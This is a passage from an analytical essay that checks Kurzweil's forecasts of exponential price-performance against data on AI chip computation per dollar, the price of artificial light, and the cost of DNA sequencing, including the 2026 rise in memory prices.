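| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit, 2007–25 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 64-bit, chips with few 64-bit units | 5% | 14 years |
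| Epoch AI, AI chips sold, 2023–25 | 49% | 1.7 years |

Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation, which would add two or three percentage points to their rates.

The last row comes from Epoch AI's newest figures, which cover 24 types of chip and weight each by how much buyers spent on it. These figures are the best guide to how much computation buyers got for their money, but they cover only three years, and growth was uneven. Computation per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who checked the trend in mid-2024 might have concluded that it was over, as in the worked example of stacked S-curves.

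For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon had not sold their chips to outsiders in this period, so Epoch AI uses what they paid their manufacturing partners. With these prices, one Google chip offered about two and a half times as much computation per dollar in late 2025 as Nvidia's best. Part of that gap is Nvidia's profit, which could be removed without any advance in engineering.

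To estimate computation per dollar for computing as a whole, Coyle and Hampton had to combine figures for ordinary processors and GPUs, but nobody had data on how much of the world's computing ran on GPUs. They assumed a share of 1% in 2006 that grew by either 10% or 30% a year. Computation per dollar then grew by 4% a year from 2015 to 2022 with slow adoption and by 21% with fast adoption. A third version, with weights from the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, gave 15%. So for these seven years, the doubling time of the broad measure could be 16 years or less than four, depending on the weights. Kurzweil avoids this problem by plotting only the best machines. On such a frontier measure, the GPU replaces the ordinary processor completely, even though it doesn't help someone whose program runs one step at a time.

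### What counts as a calculation

AI chips gained much of their speed by calculating with shorter numbers. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant decimal digits, which physicists need for some simulations, while a 4-bit number can take at most 16 values. Multiplying short numbers requires far fewer transistors and moves less data, and neural networks tolerate the rounding. The table gives the peak speed of Blackwell Ultra in different formats.

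| Format | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| 4-bit | 14,000 |
| 8-bit | 4,500 |
| 16-bit | 2,250 |
| 32-bit, shortened for AI | 1,125 |
| 32-bit, ordinary | about 75 |
| 64-bit | about 1.25 |

The same chip is about 11,000 times as fast in one number format as in another. In the "shortened" format, the chip keeps only 19 of the 32 bits when it multiplies, but many comparisons count the format as 32-bit.

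Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's chips peaked in 2022 and then fell, because Nvidia gave the space on the chip to AI arithmetic. A climate scientist who needs 64-bit arithmetic could therefore see performance fall in the same chips that an AI company sees improve. In 2025 the best chip from Nvidia's rival AMD was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit work.

Chipmakers have changed the unit of calculation in other ways. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers. The first version did 64 multiplications, each with an addition, per clock cycle. From 2020 its chips could also skip half of the multiplications if at least two of every four numbers were zero. This lets Nvidia advertise twice the speed by counting the skipped operations. When Del Sozzo and colleagues include this feature, their figure for annual growth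 in 16-bit speed per dollar rises from 41% to 50%.

These choices explain much of the disagreement between published growth rates. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit performance grew by 36% a year and treated tensor cores as an additional gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues included tensor cores, looked only at Nvidia's data-centre chips, and found growth of 62% a year. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, holds that GPU performance doubles about every 13 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this rate comes from comparing older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They also doubt that engineers can keep making such gains. A number needs at least one bit, so 4-bit precision can be halved only twice more.

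Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, which makes the years comparable but leaves out the arithmetic that AI companies now buy chips to do. Epoch AI instead multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, so one 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one. This removes most of the advantage of short numbers, but Blackwell Ultra still scores about 1.6 times as high at 4 bits as at 8.

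Memory speed matters as well as arithmetic speed, because a chip has to fetch each number from memory before it can use it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew by only 9% a year, and memory speed per dollar by about 8%. For a program that spends most of its time waiting for data, computation per dollar would have doubled about every nine years.

Kurzweil's original table ignores how many bits each number has, so under its rule the move to 4-bit arithmetic counts as progress like any other. This is reasonable for AI, where users care about the answer and not the precision of the arithmetic. But it means the unit on the vertical axis changed in his favor during the period that tests his forecast.

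### Kurzweil's forecasts

In 2001 Kurzweil expected computation per dollar to double every year, and then even faster. His formula gives a doubling time of about 11 months for 2023. Ordinary processors came close from 2000 to 2005, when their throughput per dollar doubled about every 14 months. The estimates above for later years are all slower. The shortest doubling time, Epoch AI's 1.7 years for AI chips, is almost twice as long as he expected, and most of the others are two years or more.

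Kurzweil's own data are more favorable to his case. The 1998 PC in his first table offered 133 million calculations per second for $1,000. The newest machine on the chart in his 2024 book offers 135 billion per second for one dollar. After inflation, that is about 21 doublings in 25 years, or one every 14 months. But no chip of 2023 offered that much 32-bit arithmetic for the money, so the new figure almost certainly counts operations on shorter numbers. The processor in the 1998 PC could add eight 8-bit numbers with one instruction, which Kurzweil's table doesn't count. If the new figure is for 8-bit operations, counting them for the 1998 PC too removes three doublings and lengthens the doubling time to about 17 months.

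His best-known forecast was that $1,000 would buy the capability of one human brain "around the year 2023". The 2001 essay put that capability at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. This was twice the figure in his 2005 appendix. Elsewhere in the essay, he gave the date for personal computers as "around 2020".

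From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's forecast also switched to counting the simple calculations that a neural network needs, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He correctly expected this kind of calculation to dominate eventually, well before most of the chip industry did. It is therefore fair to score him on short-number AI arithmetic, since he said in advance that he would use something like it.

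Even so, he was too optimistic. In the 1998 dollars of his first table, $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second on the newest machine in his 2024 chart, about 80 times less than he forecast. He had predicted 27 doublings from the 1998 PC, but there were 21. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 show that the same sum bought about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, still nearly 60 times less than he forecast. If computation per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will reach his figure in about 2035.

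A twelve-year delay is modest for a forecast that covers a factor of more than 100 million, and almost nobody else made one so specific. But the delay comes from growth being slower than he forecast, so it is longer for his later dates. He expected $1,000 to buy as much computation as all human brains together, 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second, around 2049. At the slower rate, another ten-billion-fold increase from 2035 would take until about 2091.

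The brain forecast would also have been correct with a lower estimate of the brain's computing speed. Moravec put it at about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and $1,000 bought at least that much by 2023. Kurzweil called his own estimate "conservatively high". Moravec's may be a better estimate of the brain, but it has no bearing on whether Kurzweil predicted the price of computation correctly.

He did somewhat better on supercomputers. He expected one to reach brain capacity by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 passed that level, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in 2013, in demanding 64-bit arithmetic. Governments could reach the target nearly on time by buying more chips, which doesn't increase computation per dollar.

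Kurzweil thought it "obvious" that chips would expand into the third dimension, the sixth paradigm, when Moore's law ran out in the 2010s. He gave circuits made of carbon nanotubes as an example and later called this three-dimensional molecular computing. Memory has partly moved in this direction. Since 2016 Nvidia's data-centre chips have used stacks of memory chips, which more than doubled their memory speed when introduced. But the stacks are ordinary silicon, and the circuits that do the calculating are still mostly flat. No company sells a general-purpose computer made of nanotubes or other molecules.

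The growth that did occur came from flat silicon chips with more parallel units, more specialised circuits and numbers with fewer bits. Kurzweil had listed parallel processing among the kinds of "cleverness" that his measure would capture, and it did capture these changes. He defined the fifth paradigm as the integrated circuit, which includes the GPU. Calling the GPU a sixth paradigm because the trend continued would be choosing the boundary in hindsight. His measure kept rising after Moore's law ended, but more slowly and without the successor technology he had named.

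The 2024 chart shows an average of one doubling about every 19 months over roughly 85 years. Epoch AI's doubling time for AI chips is almost the same, at 20 months. That is an impressive match for the plain exponential version of his argument, though it depends on picking the fastest-improving kind of chip. The match also counts against the double exponential version, because if growth had been accelerating for 85 years, the latest doublings should be much faster than the average.

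### The price rises of 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, just before prices began to rise sharply. AI companies were buying so many memory chips that too few were left for everyone else. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) reported that this was the chip's nineteenth monthly record in a row and more than twice its price a year before. The chip had not changed, but its three main makers had begun to serve AI customers first.

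Other prices followed. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) compared shop prices in September 2026 with those of a year earlier. The average 32-gigabyte set of new memory cost 363% more, and a common type of two-terabyte drive cost 137% more. GPUs contain memory too, and *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reported that their prices had soared. *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) attributed the reported server price increases to memory costs.

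The same shortage set different buyers back by very different amounts. If computation per dollar on AI chips grows by 49% a year, a 15% price rise cancels about four months of progress. Memory for home computers now costs 4.6 times as much. Memory per dollar on data-centre chips had been growing by 9% a year, and at that rate it would take about 18 years to offset the increase.

This looks like a shortage rather than a technology reaching its limit. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported that revenue from this type of memory rose 369% in a year while shipments rose about 4%, so makers were charging about four and a half times as much per unit. If the method had hit a physical barrier, one would expect new chips to stop improving, but here the price of existing chips rose.

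Memory shortages have usually ended when high prices led companies to build new factories, which then produced too much. The current shortage may last longer. TechRadar's *Are you ready for the RAM crisis to last another 3 years?* (2026) reported a forecast of at least three more years. Burke and colleagues argue that memory makers have broken this cycle by signing longer contracts with fewer, larger customers. But those contracts could instead encourage companies to build factories, since guaranteed sales make building less risky.

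The most likely explanation is a long pause in supply, on top of a trend in memory that had already slowed. Such pauses affect Kurzweil's measure because it divides computation by price. The forecast of three more years gives a date for checking this explanation. If memory still costs more in 2030 than in early 2025, after new factories have had time to open, the trend itself will have changed.

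## The price of artificial light

Light can be measured in the same unit across its history, whereas the meaning of a "calculation" changed as computing developed. The lumen measures visible light, giving more weight to the colours the eye sees best, and a lumen-hour is one lumen lasting one hour. A candle gives off about 13 lumens. Because the unit applies to wood fires, oil lamps, gas lamps, filament bulbs, fluorescent tubes and LEDs (chips that give off light when a current flows through them), light is a good test of whether a functional measure keeps growing as methods change.

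### Pricing light instead of lamps

Eleven years before his paper on computing, Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, used light to test whether official price statistics capture technical progress. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kg of wood over three hours and measured the firelight with a light meter. He then lit a Roman oil lamp, which burned all day on an eggcup of sesame oil and was brighter than the fire. He used the readings to calculate how many lumen-hours each fuel yielded.

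A conventional price index tracks the prices of the goods people buy, such as candles and later kerosene or electricity. When a new product replaces an old one, statisticians usually join the two price series so that the switch itself leaves the index unchanged. If a household switches from candles to gas and gets twice as much light for the same money, the price of light has halved, but the index shows no change. Nordhaus avoided this problem by measuring the price of a lumen-hour, a unit of light. He found that over the nearly two centuries since about 1800, traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or 3.6 to 3.9% a year. If the indexes miss similar gains in other products, official statistics have greatly understated the growth of real wages.

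He also calculated how many hours people had to work to buy light. The table converts the BBC's examples into the work needed to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, the amount of light a bright modern bulb produces in 54 minutes.

| Source of light | Date | Work for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wood fire | Prehistoric | 60 hours |
| Tallow candles | About 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb | 1900 | 13 minutes |
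| Tungsten-filament bulb | 1920 | Under a minute |
| Filament bulb | 1990 | 2 seconds |
| Compact fluorescent lamp | 1992 | 0.4 seconds |

These figures exaggerate the progress in lighting. Wages rose, so an hour of work bought more of everything. A wood fire also cooks food and heats a room, so it is unfair to count all 60 hours toward light. But light was expensive in money too. George Washington calculated that burning one candle of whale wax for five hours a night would cost £8 a year, which the BBC puts at well over $1,000 today.

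The measured gain also depends on the final lamp chosen. In a passage quoted by AIER, an American economics institute, Nordhaus put the gain in efficiency between 1800 and 1992 at 900-fold, or about 3.5% a year, ending with the compact fluorescent lamp. If he had stopped at the filament bulb of 1990, the gain would have been about 190-fold, or 2.8% a year.

### Seven centuries of British prices

In *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, Fouquet and Pearson (2005) traced the price of light in what became the United Kingdom. For the early centuries they used the prices that colleges, hospitals and other institutions paid for candles. They combined the price of each fuel with the amount of light it yielded, leaving out the price of the lamps, then averaged across the fuels in use. Their series therefore follows the light that people ordinarily bought, whereas Nordhaus's is closer to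 the most efficient lighting available at the time.

The prices below are for a million lumen-hours in the money of 2000, and the growth rates follow from them.

| Period | Price of light, start to end | Growth in light per pound, per year | Doubling time | Growth in light per unit of energy, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300–1750 | £19,875 to £13,690 | 0.1% | over 800 years | 0.1% |
| 1750–1800 | £13,690 to £6,630 | 1.5% | 48 years | 0.4% |
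| 1800–1850 | £6,630 to £1,175 | 3.5% | 20 years | 3.4% |
| 1850–1900 | £1,175 to £276 | 2.9% | 24 years | 2.0% |
| 1900–1950 | £276 to £10 | 6.9% | 10 years | 6.5% |
| 1950–2000 | £10 to £1.70 | 3.6% | 20 years | 1.5% |

The 1900 figure of £276 is doubtful. Dividing Fouquet and Pearson's average fuel price for that year by their average efficiency gives about £120, less than half as much. Averaging across very different fuels may explain the gap. With £120, growth would have been 4.7% a year before 1900 and 5.1% after it, so the burst in the early twentieth century may be partly an artefact of the 1900 figure. Fouquet and Pearson advise readers to rely on broad trends and orders of magnitude.

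With either figure, the price of light does not follow a single exponential. It barely fell for 450 years, and it rose by nearly half between 1700 and the mid-1740s, partly because of a tax on candles. Light per pound has grown quickly but unevenly since 1800. Its growth has not accelerated steadily, since the rate was almost the same in 1950–2000 as in 1800–1850. As with computing, a curve through the whole period would bend upward mainly because of one break in the trend.

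Individual lighting methods did level off, as Kurzweil's argument requires. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* reports that electric lamps became five times as efficient between 1879 and 1913. Nordhaus's figures, listed in Human Progress's *lighting costs near nothing now*, show filament bulbs improving from 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 to 14.2 in 1990, also about fivefold. Nearly all the improvement in filament bulbs therefore came before the First World War. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* shows that candles improved less than threefold from 1700 to 1900 and gas lighting about thirteenfold from 1800 to 1950. Most of the gain in Britain's average came from switching from one method to another.

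Switching to new kinds of lighting took decades. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, date the move from candles to gas from the 1810s to about 1850. Even then, many households could not afford to install pipes until coin-operated meters arrived in the 1890s, and poorer families used kerosene. Electricity at first cost five times as much as gas per unit of energy, but electric lamps were ten times as efficient. The rapid shift to electricity came only in the 1930s, so much of the growth after 1900 came from the spread of an invention already decades old.

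Between 1900 and 1950, the price of light fell about 27-fold, even though the average price of energy for lighting rose from 6p to 10p per kilowatt-hour. Anyone who tracked only fuel prices would have missed the fall, which strongly supports Kurzweil's advice to measure function. Between 1950 and 2000, lamp efficiency only doubled while the price of energy for lighting fell by a factor of 2.5, so cheaper electricity contributed slightly more than better lamps to making light cheaper.

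### LEDs

Progress sped up again with LEDs. The U.S. Department of Energy (2015) reported that between 2008 and 2014 the manufacturer Lumileds raised the efficiency of its warm-white LEDs from about 40 to more than 120 lumens per watt. The price of enough LEDs to produce 1,000 lumens fell from about $15 to $2.50. Efficiency grew by 20% a year, and light output per dollar spent on LEDs grew by 35% a year.

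The pace has since slowed. In *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities*, a research plan for the same department, Pattison, Hansen and colleagues (2022) put cool-white LEDs at 185 lumens per watt in 2020 under standard test conditions. This was up from about 85 a decade earlier, an increase of 8% a year. They projected 228 for 2025, 246 for 2030 and only 250 for 2050. They also expected the price of LEDs per lumen to fall by only about 4% a year until 2035.

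The LED bulbs in shops improved less than the LEDs inside them. In the United States, the efficiency of a household LED bulb near the top of the range rose from 69 to 92 lumens per watt over about a decade. Manufacturers used much of the improvement in LEDs to cut prices, by fitting fewer of them in each bulb and running each one at higher power, which wastes more energy.

### The ceiling on lumens per watt

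Pattison and colleagues fitted S-curves to the efficiency of LEDs because the lumen itself sets a limit. The number of lumens a lamp gives per watt is

L = 683 × E × ∫ y(λ) B(λ) dλ

where E is the share of the electrical power that leaves the lamp as light or other radiation, B(λ) describes how that radiation is spread across wavelengths, and y(λ) is the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither E nor the integral can exceed 1. The maximum is therefore 683 lumens per watt, for a perfect lamp that emits only green light at 555 nanometres, where the eye is most sensitive.

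White light needs other colours too, which the eye sees less well, so its maximum efficacy is lower. In *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, Murphy (2013) calculated a maximum of 250 to 370 lumens per watt, depending on how much of the red and blue ends of the spectrum is left out. Pattison and colleagues use a limit of about 414 for white light with reasonable colour quality. A mixture of a few very narrow bands of colour can reach this limit, though Murphy warned that small errors in the mixture spoil the colours.

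| Source or limit | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Whale-wax candle | 0.10 |
| Early gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 14 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 | 68 |
| *Limit for an ideal glowing hot object* | *96* |
| Cool-white LED, 2020 | 185 |
| *Practical limit for today's type of white LED* | *250* |
| *Limit for white light by any method* | *250–414* |
| *Limit for green light by any method* | *683* |

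The limits of 96 and 250 lumens per watt each apply to one way of producing light. A filament glows because it is hot, and at 2,800 kelvin an ideal hot object emits only 6% of its radiation as visible light. It would be most efficient at about 6,640 kelvin, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun and far above the melting point of tungsten. LEDs passed the limit of 96 because they don't need heat to produce light. Today's white LEDs lose energy in a different way, when a coating called a phosphor turns some of their blue light into yellow and red.

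Lamps that mix light from separate red, green, blue and amber LEDs would avoid that loss. They reached only 138 lumens per watt in 2020, mainly because green and amber LEDs are inefficient, but Pattison and colleagues think that about 330 is possible. These lamps are the kind of successor that Kurzweil looks for, and they are already used where lamps need to change colour. But even reaching 330 would improve on the limit of 250 lumens per watt by only about a third.

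The ceilings for white and green light apply to every method of lighting, because they follow from the definition of the lumen and the sensitivity of the eye. A forecaster could have used them without waiting for the curve to flatten. Extending Nordhaus's 900-fold trend from the best lamp of 1992 gives 414 lumens per watt in 2043 and 683 in 2057. Beyond 2057 the forecast is physically impossible, even though the trend had lasted for nearly two centuries and several changes of method. Kurzweil's fourth premise, that the next method will arrive in time, fails here because no method could supply the next tenfold gain.

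### Why the price can keep falling

The price of light has no such limit, because it also depends on the cost of lamps and electricity. A typical household bulb in Pattison and colleagues' comparison gives 800 lumens at 81 lumens per watt, costs about $4 and lasts 25,000 hours. Spread over its life, the bulb costs about 20 cents per million lumen-hours. Electricity for the same amount of light costs about $1.33, at the 11 cents per kilowatt-hour implied by the report's estimates of savings, which brings the total to $1.53.

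Making the bulb free would therefore cut the price of light by only 13%. If the bulb were also perfect, at 414 lumens per watt, the price would fall to about 26 cents, a sixfold improvement. At the rate light per pound grew in Britain from 1950 to 2000, that improvement would take about 50 years. After that, light could get cheaper only as fast as electricity did. Over the same period, the amount of energy for lighting that a pound bought in Britain grew by about 1.8% a year. If electricity kept getting cheaper at that rate, the amount of light a pound buys would double every 38 years instead of every 20.

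Recent British prices suggest that even this is not guaranteed. In Our World in Data's updated series, a million lumen-hours cost £2.15 in 2023, at 2000 prices. Fouquet and Pearson's figure for 2000 is lower, at £1.70, but the two series are not directly comparable, because the new series' price for the 1300s is also higher, at about 1.7 times the older figure. If the price for 2000 should be raised by the same proportion, the amount of light a pound buys grew by about 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2023. That is much slower than in the previous half-century, even though LEDs were replacing filament bulbs. Higher electricity prices are the most likely reason.

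Price is therefore the better variable for predicting what light will cost, while lumens per watt is more useful for judging how much lamps can still improve. A long-range price forecast becomes a forecast about power stations, a different technology with its own limits.

Changing the function being measured can raise the limit on improvement again. Pattison and colleagues report that well under 1% of the light from a fitting reaches anyone's eye. If the goal is to help people see, aiming light better and switching it off in empty rooms could in principle save far more energy than any improvement to the lamp. They made such savings an explicit focus of their research plan, partly because LEDs had already become very efficient. This makes sense as energy policy, but it changes the function from producing light to delivering it to the eye, much as Kurzweil replaced travel with communication.

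## The cost of sequencing DNA

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its chemical units, called bases. A human genome, one full set of a person's DNA, has about 3 billion of them. From 2001 to 2007, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by about a third each year. Laboratories then adopted a new method, and over the next four years the cost fell by a factor of more than 900. Cost per genome is a functional measure of the kind Kurzweil recommends, yet it began falling much faster when the method changed.

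### Two ways of reading DNA

Laboratories break a genome's DNA into pieces, sequence each piece, and use a computer to put the results in order, because no common method reads a genome from end to end. The sequence from one piece is called a read.

Sanger sequencing dates from 1977. A laboratory makes many copies of one piece of DNA and mixes in a few altered bases that stop the copying wherever they are added. This produces copies of every length, each ending in a dye whose colour identifies its last base. An electric field pulls the copies through a thin tube, shortest first, and a detector records the colours as they pass. Each read is 500 to 600 bases long, but a tube handles only one piece at a time. One 2003 machine with 96 tubes would have needed 26 years to sequence a genome, according to slides from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2010).

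Massively parallel machines fix millions of pieces of DNA to a surface and read them at once. In the most common version, the machine adds one dyed base to every piece, photographs the surface, and repeats. Each photograph records the next base of every piece, which spreads the cost of the camera, the chemicals and the operator across millions of reads. By NHGRI's figures, a 2007 machine read about 220 times as many bases a day as the 2003 machine.

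These reads were only 75 to 150 bases long, however, and short pieces are harder to put in order. Laboratories compensate by reading each base more times. In its cost estimates, NHGRI assumes an average of 6 reads per base for Sanger sequencing and 30 for the main parallel machines.

### The cost series

NHGRI collected costs from the sequencing centres it funded. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* gives the full series of costs per genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* gives the cost per million raw bases (bases as they come off the machine).

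| Date | Cost per genome | Cost per million raw bases |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | $5,292 |
| October 2004 | $18,519,312 | $1,029 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | $397 |
| October 2008 | $342,502 | $3.81 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | $0.09 |
| April 2015 | $4,211 | $0.05 |
| July 2015 | $1,363 | $0.015 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $0.006 |

When the cost halves, a dollar buys twice as much sequencing, so halving times can be compared directly with the doubling times for computing.

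| Period | Fall in cost per genome | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | 13-fold | 19.5 months |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | 923-fold | 4.9 months |
| October 2011 – May 2022 | 15-fold | 33 months |

The break looks more sudden than it was. Companies began selling the new machines in about 2005, but NHGRI left them out of the series until January 2008, when it replaced the Sanger figures entirely. Had NHGRI included the new machines as centres bought them, the decline would have sped up earlier and more gradually, but the total fall by 2011 would have been about the same.

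The average for the last period includes another sudden drop. The cost halved about every four years until April 2015, then fell by two-thirds in three months, the largest step since 2011. It has since halved about every five years, or about every four after adjusting for inflation, which the series does not do. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute the 2015 drop to the HiSeq X Ten, a system from the American company Illumina. The system improved on the existing method, with largely unchanged chemistry, and the savings came from running many machines side by side.

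### Forecasts from 2007 and 2011

Suppose that a forecaster in October 2007 had extended the trend of the previous six years. The forecast for October 2011 would have been

$7,147,571 ÷ 2^(48/19.5) ≈ $1.3 million

The actual cost was $7,743, so the forecast was nearly 170 times too high. On the old trend, the cost would not have fallen that far until late 2023. Progress had slowed since 2004, so a more careful forecaster might have used only the last three years of data. That would have given a forecast of $2.0 million, which is even further off.

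A forecaster in October 2011 who expected the new rate to continue would have made the opposite error, predicting a cost of about $8 by October 2015. The actual cost was $1,245, about 150 times as much. The table compares this forecast with two more cautious ones made at the same time.

| Trend extended from October 2011 | October 2015 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–11, halving every 4.9 months | $8 | $0.0001 |
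| 2001–11, halving every 8.9 months | $185 | $0.39 |
| 2001–07, halving every 19.5 months | $1,411 | $86 |
| Actual cost | $1,245 | $525 |

The best forecast left out the most recent four years of data. But its accuracy in 2015 was lucky, because six months earlier, before the HiSeq X Ten affected the figures, it would have been 2.4 times too low. By 2022 it was six times too low.

In 2010, Physics Today reported that costs seemed to be dropping tenfold a year and that a speaker had predicted $1,000 genomes within a couple of years. NHGRI's centres did not get below $1,000 until February 2019. The decline had already slowed by 2010. The cost fell 21-fold in the year after October 2007, but only two- to fivefold in each of the next three years.

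In 2007, someone who compared the output of the new sequencing machines with that of the old ones could have foreseen a large fall in cost, though perhaps not its size. This supports Kurzweil's habit of looking for a technology's successor while the successor is still limited to niche uses. But the forecast would have come from knowledge of the machines, and the cost curve would have added little to it.

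### A trend that broke upward

The costs of Sanger sequencing and its successor do not follow a single exponential, although Kurzweil's second premise implies that they should. A straight line drawn on a logarithmic scale from the first point in the series to the last shows the cost halving every 14 months, but in October 2011 the line is 33 times the actual cost. In Kurzweil's computing table, the two changes of method after 1945 brought gains of only ninefold and twofold. Land speed jumped by only about 50% when jets arrived.

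The case supports Kurzweil's fourth premise, that a successor will arrive in time. The new method came while Sanger sequencing was still getting cheaper, though more slowly than before. Money had also gone into the search for a successor early, as he would expect. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, a programme to develop technology for a $1,000 genome ran alongside NHGRI's large-scale sequencing. Someone who trusted Kurzweil's argument would have been right that the limits of Sanger sequencing would not stop progress, but wrong by more than a decade about when a genome would cost $10,000.

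The series contains just one change of method, which gives little basis for defending the premise on the grounds that fast and slow periods average out. If the cost keeps halving every five years, as it has since mid-2015, it will meet the 2007 forecaster's line again in about 2033, at roughly $100 a genome. But that would be a coincidence, and a forecast that is far too high for a quarter of a century is of little use in the meantime.

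### Carlson's curves and Moore's law

The biophysicist Rob Carlson plotted the falling cost of sequencing before NHGRI published its series. He began in 2000, when he had to telephone people for estimates and search technical notes for data on machines. Carlson (2022) recalls that a reviewer of his 2003 paper was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". The graphs became known as Carlson curves, and Kurzweil began to cite them.

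In Carlson's table, sequencing one base cost $25 in 1990, $1 in 1992 and 5 cents in 2003. The cost halved every 17 months if measured from 1990, but every 31 months if measured from 1992. Whether sequencing improved faster or slower than Moore's law therefore depends on whether the 1990 estimate is included.

Carlson's later figures have problems too. They fall 33-fold between 2004 and 2006, while NHGRI's cost per raw base fell less than twofold from mid-2004 to mid-2006. Carlson may have counted the new machines earlier, or changed what he was counting. His figures then fall a thousandfold between 2014 and 2015, which is almost certainly an error. At his 2015 figure, the 90 billion raw bases needed for a genome would have cost $144, about a ninth of what NHGRI reported for October 2015. Carlson recommends that everyone use NHGRI's data.

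When Kelly asked Carlson how much of the progress was due to Moore's law, Carlson credited mostly parallel operation, new methods and cheaper chemicals. The Technium quotes his view that if Moore's law stopped, "I don't think it would have much effect". Before 2008 this was hard to check, because sequencing and computing were improving at similar rates. Data from the following years strongly support his view. Between October 2007 and October 2011, Moore's law would have cut costs fourfold, while sequencing costs fell 923-fold. Cheap computers may still have been necessary for putting billions of short reads in order, but they can't explain most of the fall.

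Carlson made an exception for data analysis, which he told Kelly cost at least as much as reading the DNA. If so, making sequencing free would have cut the combined cost by at most half, and Moore's law would have mattered a good deal to anyone who wanted a genome interpreted.

He also denied that his curves were laws. "There is no technological determinism here," he wrote in 2022, adding that prices might sometimes rise. He was thinking mainly of DNA synthesis, which means making DNA to order. Companies in that business have often sold below cost and gone bankrupt, so prices depend partly on how much money investors are willing to lose.

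### What counts as a genome

NHGRI estimates the cost per genome by multiplying the cost of a raw base by the size of the genome and the number of times each base must be read. For much of the series, the centres mostly sequenced DNA other than human genomes, including that of chimpanzees, chickens and honeybees.

The multiplier matters because it changed with the sequencing method. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of a raw base fell about 4,600-fold, five times as much as the cost of a genome, because the newer method needed five times as many raw bases per genome. A forecaster who tracked raw bases would therefore have seen a larger break in the trend than one who tracked genomes. Since nobody wants raw bases for their own sake, the genome is the better functional measure.

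The kind of genome sequence being priced also changed. The Human Genome Project, the international effort that sequenced the first human genome, aimed for a finished sequence with very few gaps or errors. Popular comparisons often use its total US budget of $2.7 billion as the starting price, but that budget also covered mapping, ethics research, and work on yeast, worms and flies. The National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the first draft cost about $300 million and that finishing it cost another $150 million. In 2006, a draft would have cost about $14 million and a finished genome $20–25 million.

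Most later genomes are drafts that laboratories compare with the reference sequence from the Human Genome Project. Wetterstrand and LoTempio therefore say that the $1,000 genome is "really the $1000 alignment". Part of the fall in cost came from no longer having to work out the order of the DNA pieces from scratch. This saves money for a doctor looking for a mutation, but it doesn't help a biologist sequencing a species that has no reference.

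Newer machines produce much longer reads, which make it easier to assemble a genome from scratch and to detect large rearrangements. Short reads are still better for DNA that is already in fragments, as in preserved tumour samples. Long reads cost more per genome. Biocompare reports that one maker, Oxford Nanopore, is aiming for about $345. But price per genome may be the wrong comparison for a hospital. Omics! Omics!'s *ASHG Notebook* (2026) describes a laboratory at Radboud University in the Netherlands that sequences about 5,000 genomes a year with long reads. Alexander Hoischen, who works there on rare diseases, argues that long-read sequencing can replace 15 older technologies in his laboratory. A laboratory like this one would do better to track the cost of a diagnosis, for which no comparable series exists.

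### Prices up to 2026

NHGRI's published series ends in May 2022 at $525. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve can replace it, because the available products now differ so much. Most newer figures are manufacturers' prices, which include fewer of the costs than NHGRI's figures did. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* explains that the "$1,000 genome" meant $1,000 of chemicals. Illumina reached that figure in early 2014, five years before the full cost at NHGRI's centres, including labour, machines and overheads, fell below $1,000.

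Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person’s genetic code* (2022) reported that Illumina expected its new machines to cut the cost of sequencing a person's genome from about $600 to $200. Illumina (2025) still gave a price of around $200. The company had about 80% of the world market in 2022, so weak competition may partly explain the slow decline.

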